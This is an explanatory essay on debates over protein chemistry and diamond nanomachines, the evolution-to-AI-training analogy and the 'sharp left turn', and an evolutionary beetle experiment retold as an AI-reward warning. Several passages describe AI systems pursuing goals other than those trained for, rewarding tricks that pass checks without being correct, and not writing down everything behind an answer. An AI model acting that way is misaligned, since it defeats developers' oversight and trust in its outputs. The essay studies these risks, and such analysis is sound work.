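Chemists measure a bond's strength by the energy needed to break it, usually in kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), where a mole is about 6 × 10²³ bonds. For comparison, the energy of random heat motion at room temperature is about 2.5 kJ/mol.

| Attraction | How it arises | Typical energy (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Covalent bond | Two atoms share electrons | Hundreds; about 350 between two carbon atoms |
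| Ionic bond | Opposite electric charges attract | 170 to 1,500 in dry materials, far less in water |
| Hydrogen bond | A hydrogen atom with a slight positive charge attracts a nearby atom such as oxygen | About 10 to 40 |
| Van der Waals force | Brief shifts in the electrons of neighbouring atoms make the atoms attract | 0.4 to 4 |

A protein starts as a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Covalent bonds hold each amino acid together and join it to the next. Parts of the chain then coil into helices or line up side by side in sheets, held in place by hydrogen bonds between different stretches of the chain's backbone. The whole chain also folds into a three-dimensional shape, held by ionic bonds, hydrogen bonds and van der Waals forces between the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. In some proteins, covalent bonds between sulfur atoms, called disulfide bonds, also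 hold the folds together.

One of the main causes of folding is the hydrophobic effect, which is not a bond. Oily parts of the chain do not mix with water, so they gather inside the protein. The chain's tendency to wriggle freely partly offsets all these influences, and a typical folded protein is only 20 to 60 kJ/mol more stable than an unfolded one, less than a fifth of the energy of a single carbon–carbon bond. Heat can therefore unfold a protein without breaking its chain, as happens when an egg white cooks.

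Yudkowsky's statement is wrong about a protein's chain but roughly right about its fold, which depends mostly on weak attractions. However, van der Waals forces are only some of these attractions, and usually not the most important.

### Six versions of the statement

Titotal quoted six versions of the statement. In the bluntest, a comment on a post about technology, Yudkowsky wrote that biology "sticks to ionic bonds and proteins held together by van der Waals forces". In a TED talk, he spoke of "covalently bonded equivalents of biology", which wrongly suggests that living things are not already covalently bonded. Others had the form "van der Waals forces instead of covalent bonds". Titotal argued that saying Y holds something together instead of Z implies that Z does not matter.

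To show how much covalent bonds matter, titotal counted the bonds in textbook diagrams. All the bonds in the chain were covalent, as were about 90% of those in a sheet, where the rest were hydrogen bonds. Titotal also pointed out that organisms make strong materials when they need them, such as wood, horn, bone and spider silk.

Weak bonds are also useful. They let an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, hold molecules in place while they react and then let them go. Titotal compared building with covalent bonds alone to laying bricks in gloves covered with superglue.

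### The weakest link

Yudkowsky replied that a material breaks at its weakest point. A frame of steel beams joined with Scotch tape is only as strong as the tape, unless the builder has found a clever way to spread the load. Flesh contains many covalent bonds, but it breaks at the weaker connections between its parts, and diamond has no such weak connections. He said he was addressing people who might imagine that living things are soft because life requires it, and he wanted to give them a mechanical reason.

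Yudkowsky also argued that evolution would have missed stronger designs because it changes organisms through small mutations, each of which has to work at the time. Many slight variants of a weakly bonded structure also work, but few variants of a strongly bonded one do. An engineer, by contrast, can change several parts at once. His example was the freely rotating wheel, which is useless without a bearing. He knew of only three cases in biology.

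Yudkowsky made two concessions. He agreed that the sentence about what biology "sticks to" was badly put, because lignin, the substance that stiffens wood, is a covalent network, and he said he would retire it. He also had a qualm about his usual explanation of why living tissue is weaker than diamond, which is static cling, because it fails for bone. The ionic bonds in bone mineral are individually as strong as the bonds in diamond, he wrote, and bone is weaker mainly because its structure is irregular and full of fault lines.

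A LessWrong reader added that strength is different from toughness, a material's resistance to cracking. Another reader reported that on the scale engineers use for toughness, ordinary natural diamond scores about 2 and bone scores 2 to 4, reaching 20 in places where small cracks deflect a larger one. Some artificial diamond scores over 26. Yudkowsky had not expected bone to do better than diamond in any such test, and said that if it did, this changed his sense of which metaphors were valid.

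A physicist in the same discussion estimated that the best carbon composite that engineers could make would be stronger than bone, tooth and spider silk by less than a factor of ten. Yudkowsky had said in his reply that the forces in proteins and diamond differ by a factor of a hundred. If the physicist's estimate is right, stronger materials are possible, as Yudkowsky concluded, but their advantage is much smaller than his explanation suggests.

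### What he wrote and what he meant

Yudkowsky's reply mostly reinterprets the disputed sentences. On his account, they were about the places where living matter gives way, and they are roughly true of those places. His statements from before anyone objected partly support him. In the TED talk, he contrasted stronger machines with "proteins that fold together and are held together by static cling", so he evidently had folding in mind. The earliest version, in the Sequences, appears in a list of flaws in the human body that also includes the retina, and concerns what a good designer would have done differently.

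But none of the six versions mentions that the chain itself is covalent, and readers who already knew the chemistry did not all interpret the sentence the same way. Yudkowsky explained that he meant the forces that keep a protein folded. Habryka and a commenter on LessWrong, both defending him, thought the sentence was about what holds different proteins to each other. A beginner had no way to choose between these meanings. One reader from the general public, the audience Yudkowsky said he was writing for, reported understanding the sentence in the false sense.

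Neither reinterpretation makes "van der Waals" the right name for the forces. Some chemistry texts count hydrogen bonds as van der Waals forces, as titotal acknowledged, but even those texts would not include the hydrophobic effect. When a specialist suggested that the hydrophobic effect mattered most, Yudkowsky answered that people have no everyday experience of it sticking things together. This is a fair reason to talk about static cling to a lay audience, but it does not justify using the technical name of a different force.

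Titotal wrote an accurate version that was just as short. Titotal described proteins as long chains that fold up and are held in place by various forces, some of them weak, and the proposed machines as dense crystals with covalent bonds throughout. This version supports Yudkowsky's argument equally well, and a chemist would have found little in it to object to.

### Specialists on both sides

A computational protein engineer commented that the picture of folded spaghetti held together by static cling was "obviously incorrect as a matter of fact", but had found it a good analogy from the start because it captures something important about how proteins behave. A protein whose shape depended entirely on covalent bonds should keep working over a much wider range of temperatures and in many more liquids. Another commenter, with a degree in chemistry, checked titotal's article and said it was correct,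 and that Yudkowsky had at best drawn a bad analogy and had probably misunderstood the subject.

Titotal also posted the article on awful.systems, a forum hostile to LessWrong. An organic chemist called skillissuer broadly agreed with it there but thought that counting bonds was meaningless. The chemist granted that Yudkowsky was right about some proteins, which keep their shape mainly through non-covalent attractions. The forum's hostility makes it unlikely that the chemist said this out of loyalty to Yudkowsky.

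The chemist's example was Kevlar, the fibre in bulletproof vests. A single strand of it is not much stronger than a strand of polyester. Kevlar is strong because each unit of a strand forms four hydrogen bonds with neighbouring strands. Breaking a strong covalent bond, such as the one between carbon and hydrogen in benzene, takes about 113 kilocalories per mole, and breaking a hydrogen bond in a protein sheet takes 4 to 9. So 13 to 28 hydrogen bonds have as much energy as one covalent bond, and seven units form 28. If a strand overlaps its neighbours by more than seven units, pulling on it will break it before it slides out.

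This estimate is rough, because the force needed to break a bond depends on more than its energy, and pulling along the strand would not break the bond used in the comparison. But cotton thread shows the same principle. Only friction holds its short fibres together, yet many of them snap when a well-twisted thread breaks.

The example weakens both arguments. Titotal's 90% figure could not show that covalent bonds determine a protein's strength. Yudkowsky's weakest-link rule holds for links in a row, where each carries the whole load, but hydrogen bonds along a fibre share the load. According to the chemist, the proteins that give tissue its strength, such as collagen and keratin, work in the same way as Kevlar, and their covalent chains run the whole length of the protein. Collagen also has covalent links between its chains, so it is not obvious that flesh tears because weak bonds break.

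The chemist also objected to Yudkowsky's account of bone. Yudkowsky had written that calcium atoms have more protons than carbon atoms and that the extra protons help make stronger bonds but add weight. But calcium in bone has a charge of +2, and a larger ion with the same charge attracts its neighbours less strongly. Titotal made a similar point about silicon, which forms the same crystal structure as diamond but has heavier atoms and weaker bonds. Yudkowsky told another critic that he had meant strength relative to weight, but this still assumes that a bigger nucleus makes a stronger bond.

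Titotal had also doubted that a stiff, fully covalent structure could do the work of an enzyme, which changes shape around the molecules it holds. The chemist replied that some small covalent catalysts already do this work and that stiffness can even help, though these catalysts are generally less active than enzymes. A diamond machine would lack an easy way to recycle its parts. Cells constantly break down damaged proteins into amino acids and reuse them, whereas a broken piece of diamond would have to be taken apart atom by atom.

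### Errors in the critic's post

With permission, Titotal added the chemist's first comment to the article in full, including its criticism. Titotal also added a warning that the number of bonds matters as well as their type. The article kept its original summary, which said that covalent bonds mainly hold proteins together and hydrogen bonds come second, but Titotal added a new one beneath it that distinguishes the chain from the fold. Titotal labelled most of these changes, so readers can see what the article used to say, whereas Cannell added the word "irreversible" to his essay without a note.

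In another addition, titotal ranked Yudkowsky's sentences from most to least wrong. Titotal accepted one of them, which says that van der Waals forces hold proteins together and are much weaker than covalent bonds, because it does not say "instead of". Titotal wrote that there would have been no article if this had been the only version.

The corrections were incomplete. The article still gives the 90% count, even though it also includes the chemist's comment that such a figure is not meaningful. In *titotal's Quick takes* (2023), a thread on the EA Forum, titotal complained about the article's downvotes and said that an organic chemist had fact-checked all of it. In fact, the chemist had volunteered comments after publication and had rejected one of the article's main measurements.

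Habryka replied in the thread with a long list of faults in the article. The article claimed that nobody who knew the structure of proteins would speak of covalently bonded alternatives to biology, but the protein engineer had found the idea perfectly sensible. It also claimed that anybody with a background in chemistry or biology who heard such a phrase would dismiss everything else the speaker said. Titotal accepted that this was an overstatement and promised to edit it, but the sentence remained in the EA Forum version.

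They also argued about ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Titotal objected to Yudkowsky's description of them as "general assemblers" because they only link amino acids. Habryka replied that proteins do or make nearly everything else in a cell, so this was like denying that a computer's processor is general because it only follows instructions. Titotal saw the point but still thought Yudkowsky's wording would make people believe that ribosomes could directly build machines out of other materials.

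Titotal had tried to show how odd Yudkowsky's "instead of" was by asking whether anyone would say that flesh, instead of the skeleton, holds an animal's body together. The example was meant to sound absurd, but Habryka replied that it is true, because without flesh the bones would fall in a heap. Titotal answered that without bones the flesh would collapse too.

Titotal and Habryka both made other mistakes. Titotal wrote that ribosomes read DNA, but they read RNA copies of it. Titotal also reported, as if this counted against Yudkowsky, that *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book on molecular machines by the engineer Eric Drexler, contains nothing about van der Waals forces, but Yudkowsky had written only that a reader of the book could have worked the point out. Habryka twice gave lignin as an example of a protein with covalent bonds in its folded structure, but lignin is not a protein. Keratin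 would have been a correct example. Habryka also said that titotal had never made this point, although the article describes disulfide bonds as pins that lock a fold in place, in a passage not labeled as an edit. None of these errors changes who was right about the original sentence. Habryka's list reached 57 points and titotal's answer 10, but these scores reflect what readers thought of the whole dispute and don't show which chemical claims were correct.

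### Fingers nobody had proposed

Drexler had a similar dispute twenty years earlier. He had proposed machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in a 2001 *Scientific American* article that this could not work. He said a machine that controlled every atom in a reaction would need many tiny fingers. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

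Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley objected instead that controlling a reaction takes "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes need water, and a machine that works in water cannot make most of the materials Drexler had in mind. Drexler answered that his proposal used neither enzymes nor water.

Bhauth's *grey goo is unlikely* (2023), a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous writer on chemistry and engineering, opens with quotations that include Smalley's remark about enzymes and a complaint that he "made up an unworkable approach and argued against it". The complaint is fair regarding the fingers. Smalley's point about enzymes was also too broad, because in 2003 a team moved selected silicon atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone. But the stickiness problem remained after Drexler disowned the fingers.

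### Can anyone build with diamond?

Diamond and steel are stronger than flesh, so Yudkowsky's argument needs little support from protein chemistry to establish that stronger materials exist. Showing that a machine made of such a material could build copies of itself is much harder. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), published a little over two months before the article on proteins, examined how far researchers had got.

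Titotal traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. To most chemists, diamondoids are small cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but advocates of molecular machines use the word for almost any very stiff material. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project to build diamond structures mechanically. They planned to begin with a tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

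Titotal went through one of the project's papers and found that the atoms attach easily to the surface but also stay attached to the tool, which tends to take them with it when it pulls away. In the paper's simulations, a tool with a germanium tip left the atoms behind in one attempt out of five, and one with a silicon tip never did. Two tools that touched could also fuse together. This is much like Smalley's stickiness, in a design that somebody had actually proposed. In a more advanced simulation in a later paper, the germanium tool succeeded every time. Titotal found that surprising but did not feel qualified to reject it, and a commenter suggested that the first calculation had left out the energy of the atoms' vibrations.

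Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had earlier criticised the project, led its only team of experimenters. In a 2004 debate, he asked how anyone would find one microscopic tool with another, and said he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck to the tip. Unlike Smalley, he objected to a published reaction, so the proposers had something specific to answer, and the correspondence led to a collaboration.

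Titotal emailed Moriarty to ask what had happened. The team had spent ten months trying to image individual atoms on a diamond surface, and had got only a few poor images. On silicon, experimenters can repair a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The team changed to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. The calculations about diamond had not predicted the problem with repairing tips, and titotal could hardly have found it in the published papers.

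Titotal concluded that machines of this kind were at least 60 years away at the 2023 pace of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty also thought they were very far off. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that the pace of human research was irrelevant, because the question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He guessed a 50% chance of some very powerful self-copying factory, but only about 5% that it would use diamondoid. Titotal answered that experiments would still take time, because people would have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. Kokotajlo said that he had made up his number and that, as far as he could tell, titotal had done the same.

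Yudkowsky endorsed Kokotajlo's reply and added that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to assemble diamond. The new term avoided that objection but was open to another, since ordinary bacteria are also full of covalent bonds. The "covalently bonded" wording is one of the six versions that titotal criticised a few weeks later.

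*grey goo is unlikely* argues more broadly against any self-copying microscopic machine that works in a fundamentally different way from life and is superior to it. According to bhauth, the parts of such a machine would stick together without a liquid between them, and water is by far the best liquid. But metal parts corrode in water, and the tools for placing carbon on diamond work only in a vacuum, which a microscopic machine could not maintain because gas would leak in whenever it took in material. To control chemical reactions, the machine would need flexible catalysts, which shake too violently at ordinary temperatures for a rigid arm to position them. It would need enzymes and ribosomes anyway, and the rigid arms would add nothing.

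The post was more popular than titotal's article on proteins, with 157 points to 44 on GreaterWrong's *Chemistry*, a list of LessWrong posts on the subject. Critics of the post objected to its style of argument as well as its chemistry. One asked why the simulated tools for placing carbon did not count, since they look nothing like enzymes. Bhauth thought the point about the vacuum answered this. The same critic thought fifteen short sections, each with subtleties only an expert could judge, were bound to cause misunderstandings on a site with few experts, and recommended making fewer points and defending them thoroughly.

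Another reviewer objected that bhauth considers each problem separately and assumes that the rest of the machine works as it does in biology, when a designer could change several things at once. The reviewer also wanted a clearer definition of "superior". A machine that copies itself more slowly than a bacterium might still be worth building if it could make things that bacteria cannot, just as chip factories are worth building although they do not reproduce. A factory can also keep its vacuum behind thick walls. Bhauth's argument is therefore better evidence against tiny machines that outgrow bacteria in the open than against Yudkowsky's more general claim that stronger molecular machines are possible. In a later review of the post, bhauth reported having learned more chemistry and biology since writing it, but had not changed any of its points.

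## Asking whether two processes are alike where it matters: evolution and AI training

The best-known analogy in writing about AI risk compares the way natural selection produced humans with the way companies train AI. No table of measurements can settle whether the analogy holds, whereas Titotal and Yudkowsky could look up the strength of a chemical bond. Critics of the analogy have compared the two processes part by part, and they disagree about evolution almost as much as about AI.

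### One history and two conclusions

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies in the next generation. It produced humans, who mostly want things other than spreading their genes. For example, people use contraception and buy sweet drinks that contain no calories. Human abilities also grew very suddenly by evolutionary standards. People went from stone tools to nuclear reactors within tens of thousands of years, although their brains hardly changed in that time.

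AI training resembles this in outline. Gradient descent makes a great many small adjustments to a neural network, each meant to improve its score. Essayists therefore reason by analogy from evolution to AI training. They warn that a system may end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded, as humans did. Some also predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI quickly becomes capable in many fields at once and the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. The term comes from Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

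These conclusions rely on different parts of the history. The warning about goals starts from the fact that humans do not pursue what selection rewarded. Predicting a sharp left turn requires knowing why human abilities grew so suddenly and whether the same cause could operate in AI development.

### What happens to the learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks. In Pope's account, brains have always learned much faster than genes change, but without culture, an animal species loses everything a generation has learned when that generation dies. Selection changes the species' genes slightly, and the next generation starts learning from nothing. Human culture passes on part of what each generation has learned, which allowed learning to build up.

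Pope estimated that culture should advance about 100,000 times faster than genes, even if only a ten-thousandth of what brains learn enters the culture. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that selection makes. The ten-thousandth is a guess, and the calculation assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least one round of selection. If the fraction were one in a billion, the advantage would vanish. But Pope's argument requires only that the ratio be very large.

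| Part of the history | Human evolution | AI training, in Pope's account |
|---|---|---|
| Slow outer process | Selection shifts the genes slightly in each generation | Developers search for good designs and settings |
| Fast inner process | A brain learns throughout its life | Gradient descent adjusts a network throughout a training run |
| Balance between them | About a billion steps of learning for each step of selection | The training run already gets most of the computing power |
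| Fate of the learning | Lost at death until culture preserved some of it | Kept in the network, though the next network starts from scratch |
| Reserve waiting for release | A speed-up of 100,000 times or more | Nothing comparable |

Essayists usually compare gradient descent to natural selection, and the finished AI to a human being. Pope instead compares gradient descent to the learning inside a single brain, because gradient descent adjusts the network itself. Natural selection doesn't change what a brain has learned, only the genes from which the next brain starts.

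For the AI column, Pope relied on how developers spend their computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4 report says that extensive model-specific tuning is not feasible for very large training runs. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubted that all the tuning of GPT-4 had used as much computing power as the final training run. In Pope's view, to repeat the human leap, a developer would have to give an unsupervised inner learner about a billion times more resources than the process that shapes it gets, which would be a terrible way to build a capable AI.

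Each new model starts from scratch, which looks like a gap in this argument because the previous model's learning seems to go to waste. Pope answered that there is little to recover, because each leading model uses several times more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, for example, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest. Reusing that work perfectly would speed up progress a little, but not 100,000-fold.

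### Were humans trained and then deployed?

Pope also rejected the warning about goals, often described as a system behaving well where it was trained and badly in a new environment. On this view, our ancestors lived in the training environment and we live in the new one. Pope replied that a brain keeps learning all its life, so people in the ancestral and modern environments are the results of different training runs. Because their training data differed, we should not be surprised that they behave differently.

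Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, did not find this very reassuring. He replied to Pope that if the outcome depends so heavily on the details of training, it matters that developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods. Pope found the objection baffling and asked where else a system's goals could come from.

Pope's distinction defeats the comparison with a finished product that fails after release. But it leaves part of the observation unexplained, because Stone Age humans did not pursue genetic fitness either. They wanted sweet fruit, which happened to be good for survival, and the difference between the two aims became obvious only when factories could supply sweetness on its own. Pope argues that the brain's learning signals do not include genetic fitness, so we shouldn't expect people to care about it. An AI developer, by contrast, can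 reward the intended behaviour directly. How much this helps depends on how accurately the reward measures what the developer wants, which we can't learn from evolution.

### When an explanation cancels the evidence

Pope argued that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, then nobody should mention evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. Pope imagined a car maker called EVO-Inc, whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company use landmines as hubcaps. Pope argued that other manufacturers have nothing to learn from its accidents.

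In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz called this "quite a leap". He argued that the same standard would rule out nearly every forecast based on similar past cases, since the mechanism is never exactly the same. He also thought that if a leading car maker had fitted landmines as hubcaps, that would be valuable information about whether companies notice obvious dangers.

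Pope answered in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that general features of optimisation cause sharp left turns. The human leap supports G only if it was more likely with G than without it. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | leap) = P(leap | G) P(G) / [P(leap | G) P(G) + P(leap | not G) P(not G)].

Suppose you start with a 20% probability for G and think that G would certainly have produced the leap. If the leap had only a 10% chance of happening without G, observing it raises the probability of G to 71%. If it had a 50% chance, the probability rises to 33%. Pope thinks the loss of learning at death made the leap almost certain even without G, in which case the probability stays at about 20%.

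Mowshowitz asked readers to imagine a different history, in which civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress and most people consciously tried to spread their genes. He wrote that it would be crazy not to find that history reassuring, so the real one must count as evidence for worry. Pope replied that such a history is close to impossible and would contradict nearly all of his own models of how abilities grow.

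Both points can be true. If finding no leap would have lowered the probability of G, finding one must raise it. But if you were already 99% sure of a leap, finding one raises the probability of G only from 20% to 20.2%. "No evidence" is therefore a fair approximation for someone as confident in the explanation as Pope, but a bad one for anyone less sure of what happened in human prehistory.

### Was all the learning really lost?

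Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought Pope's confidence was unjustified. He said he wrote a full reply because Pope's essay had won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. He called the essay's account of evolution something between "speculative" and "wrong".

Pope had written that genes were the only way to pass information from one generation to the next. Kulveit listed several others. Young animals imitate their parents, inherit microbes from them, receive chemical signals before birth and grow up in surroundings that earlier generations have altered, such as a beaver's dam. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two areas of the cortex are mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. Kulveit thought this was a lot of brain capacity for copying behaviour. If passing on what brains learn was so valuable,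 and animals already had the means, it is odd that they didn't benefit from it much more.

One commenter thought these channels too weak to matter, because beavers learn nothing from dams and imitation shows how to do something but not why it works. The commenter, who admitted not having read Pope's essay, suggested slightly revising Pope's account to say that animals may pass on some of what they learn but do not keep improving it from one generation to the next. This correction seems right. Pope's sentence was false as written, since many animals learn from their parents, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that such learning did not accumulate.

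Kulveit's other objection is harder to address because it concerns what started the accumulation. He suggested that culture might be a second evolutionary search, which ran on many brains at once, much faster than the genetic one, and found fire, language and trade. Each was a large advantage in itself. To show how this differs from Pope's account, he imagined a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises an ancestor's fitness by 50%. Those ancestors could have had plenty of capacity to learn from their parents for a million years without finding the string. Once somebody found it, progress would have been abrupt, and nobody could have predicted it from the capacity of their brains.

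Human children absorb far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, which is the obvious evidence for Pope's version. But Kulveit pointed out that humans have lived with culture for about ten thousand generations and their genes have adapted to it, so their talent for learning from others may be as much a result of culture as a cause of it. Another reader noted in a comment on Pope's essay that human abilities jumped again when people took up farming and formed large societies. Culture already existed by then, so its arrival cannot explain the second jump.

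Kulveit objected that Pope's conclusion begins with "if we understand the mechanism", and that we don't. He was not defending the sharp left turn. He shared Pope's distrust of people who draw firm conclusions from human evolution, and noted that selection had kept the brains of every other species mostly in line with reproduction. His objection weakens both sides' arguments, since an unexplained leap is also a poor basis for predicting another one. An AI forecaster can still treat the leap as a reason not to rule out sudden change, but that is a much smaller claim than the one Pope attacked.

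### Other routes to a sudden jump

Pope accepted that AI progress could become very fast for reasons unrelated to evolution. AI systems might do AI research, or collect and improve their own training data. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance. He listed eight methods for aligning AI and eleven recent technical advances, and predicted that none of the 88 possible pairs would conflict catastrophically. He made an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, which a new design could easily break. He proposed testing the prediction by picking pairs at random and measuring whether the advance makes the method less effective, but he reported no results.

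The physicist Steven Byrnes asked whether one group's training run could produce abilities importantly different from those of the best model before it, a question that doesn't depend on evolution. He thought it could, because the group might have a better algorithm or a system that learns on its own, or its network might suddenly grasp a general rule after long training on examples. Pope answered that no developer would suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than its predecessors. Byrnes called this something of a strawman, since none of his scenarios required it. Pope then agreed that the jumps Byrnes described were more likely than a repeat of the human one, and said that the essay was mainly about whether evolution was evidence for them.

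The exchange also describes how a model could improve itself. The model produces many answers, a checking process picks the better ones, and the developers train the next version on those. According to Pope, this can improve a model a great deal in chess or mathematical proof, where good results are easy to tell from bad ones. In most fields, the checker's scores eventually stop matching the quality of the answers, and further training no longer helps.

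Developers have since come to rely on a closely related method, reinforcement learning on long reasoning. A model works through a problem in many written steps, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct final answer. This restores part of the analogy with evolution, because the model can do a great deal of reasoning between adjustments to the network, and training may score only the outcome. After each attempt, the reasoning is lost except for what the adjustment captured.

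However, a chain of reasoning has perhaps thousands of steps, whereas Pope counts a billion updates in a human generation, and the network does not change while it reasons. The adjustment afterward acts on the same network that did the reasoning, so less is lost than when a brain died and selection could only change the frequency of genes. Developers can also read the reasoning, though a model may not write down everything that affects its answer, and they can change what they reward. Natural selection provided no such correction when a person was learning the wrong things. Long reasoning therefore supports the warning about goals more than it supports the sharp left turn. A procedure that rewards correct answers may also reward tricks that pass the check without being correct, as Pope's own remark about scores suggests.

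The closest counterpart to culture would be an AI that kept what it learned in use and passed it on. In 2023, Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to see whether it had retained it. It had not, and Kulveit took this as a sign that AI learning was very inefficient and that large improvements might be possible. Developers can now have a system write notes for its later sessions or for other systems, which avoids some of this loss. Experiments are needed to find out whether that could release a large reserve of ability, because neither Pope's table nor Kulveit's list of animal habits can settle the question.

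### The analogy in a popular book

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the warning about goals to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of its examples is the human taste for sweetness, which helped our ancestors find energy-rich food. People now satisfy that taste with sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy.

In a LessWrong discussion of the book, one critic called natural selection "a relatively weak analogy for ML training" (ML is machine learning). There are good grounds for this, because developers choose the training data, test a model in situations they expect it to meet, and retrain it when they dislike the result. Training is therefore closer to breeding dogs for gentleness than to natural selection, and dog breeders have been fairly successful. A defender of the book, answering complaints about its purpose, replied that it made the general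 case for the public and left out the arguments that insiders enjoy, such as those over the exact probability of disaster.

That is a fair reason to leave out Pope's billion updates, but most readers will only ever see the simple version, as with the proteins and the static cling. The sucralose example shows that a selection process can produce minds with aims of their own. It cannot show how likely this is when somebody is watching the process and trying to prevent it. A forecast that everyone will die depends on that likelihood, which has to be estimated from evidence about AI systems.

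### A story about beetles

Yudkowsky had already used evolution for a similar warning in 2007. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* describes biologists of the early 1960s, the best known being the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards, who believed that predators would limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. The idea relied on group selection, in which groups with helpful members outlast or outbreed groups without them.

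Yudkowsky's objection is that the benefits of restraint go to everyone. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the cubs of unrestrained foxes eat the rabbits left over. Restraint can spread only if

C/B < F,

where C is what it costs the restrained fox, B is what its neighbours gain, and F is how closely related the neighbours are on average. If restraint costs a fox 10% of its offspring and gives its neighbours 20% more, F has to be above one half, which is closer than brothers and sisters. He also cited a simulation in which groups of helpful animals did twice as well as groups of selfish ones and helping cost 3% of an animal's fitness. In groups of 25, both types survived. In groups of 50, the selfish animals took over completely.

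Yudkowsky then turned to a laboratory experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade created strong group selection, which is rare in nature. Wade repeatedly chose groups of insects with few adults to found the next groups. According to Yudkowsky, "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae", rather than evolving restraint. He thought this was obvious in hindsight, and that the earlier biologists had missed it because they were looking for a beautiful outcome.

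Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the beetle example mattered to him professionally because people expect wonderful results from optimising for some criterion, and "oops the real result is cannibalism". The example is a memorable warning for anyone designing a reward for an AI.

### What Wade found

The essay's book edition cites one source for the experiment, a 1976 paper by Wade. In January 2024, Joe Carlsmith retold the story in an essay on AI risk and added that he could not find this result in the paper. A reader had also commented under Yudkowsky's essay that its report of the study was "not completely accurate".

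Group selection worked quickly in Wade's experiment with flour beetles. Wade selected some groups for large populations and others for small ones. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, a later study that summarises the experiment, reports that after nine rounds of selection the large-population groups averaged 178 beetles and the small-population groups only 20.

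The small groups stayed small in different ways. Some had more cannibalism than the control groups, which Wade had not selected for size, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade wrote that "there are many ways to achieve low population size". A LessWrong commenter who looked at the paper's table found that adults in the small groups ate fewer eggs and larvae on average than adults in the control groups. On its own, this seems to contradict Yudkowsky's account, but another commenter quoted Wade's explanation that the averages hide large differences between populations.

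The second commenter made a mistake too. Wade had written that the small groups matched or exceeded the controls in all the traits measured, and the commenter took this to mean that they were also more cannibalistic on average. But these traits were expected to make a population larger, so exceeding the controls meant losing fewer young to cannibals, as the table shows. Wade therefore called the small number of adults "unexpected", which it would not have been if the average beetle had eaten more of the young.

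Neither commenter could find anything in the paper about female larvae. The second noted that if adults in some populations had preferred to eat females, those populations should have had an unusual sex ratio, but the table shows no significant difference in the ratios. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky might have misread the table, reasoned that eating females would be the most efficient way to keep numbers down, or been thinking of another source, though nobody in these discussions produced one.

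### How much of the lesson survives

The essay would lose only a vivid phrase without the female larvae. The beetles that laid fewer eggs matter more, because Yudkowsky wrote that "of course" selection for small groups would not produce individuals that restrained their own breeding, and in some of Wade's populations it produced something that looks rather like that. The quoted passage does not show whether these beetles were holding back in any useful sense or were simply less healthy. Either way, the essay presents cannibalism as the only outcome when it was one of several.

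It is still true that someone who selects for a number may get it by a route they never considered, and Wade's remark about the many ways to get a small population supports this general warning better than a single gruesome result would. The remark does not support the suggestion that the pleasant answer was never a serious possibility. Yudkowsky's case against restraint among wild foxes depends on the inequality, and the experiment does not affect it because Wade imposed much stronger group selection than foxes are likely to face.

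Experiments with hens had a much better result. From the 1990s, William Muir of Purdue University bred from the most productive cages instead of the most productive individual birds. According to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026), deaths from aggressive pecking fell from 68% to under 9% by the sixth generation, while egg production more than doubled. A cage of peaceful hens lays more eggs, so selecting for egg production also selected against aggression. A beetle population can be small because the adults eat the young, so selecting for small populations gave no such protection. Much of the difference came from the choice of what to measure, which is a more useful lesson for AI training than the rule that selection produces horrific results.

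### Wade's own view of group selection

Marín, Clark and colleagues, including Wade, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 paper, *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*. They began with 2,950 articles and ended with 280 studies that they count as support for multilevel selection, which is selection acting on more than one level of life at once, such as groups and individuals. They treat Wade's 1976 experiment as the start of the laboratory work, and they report that populations always responded within a few generations in dozens of later experiments of this type.

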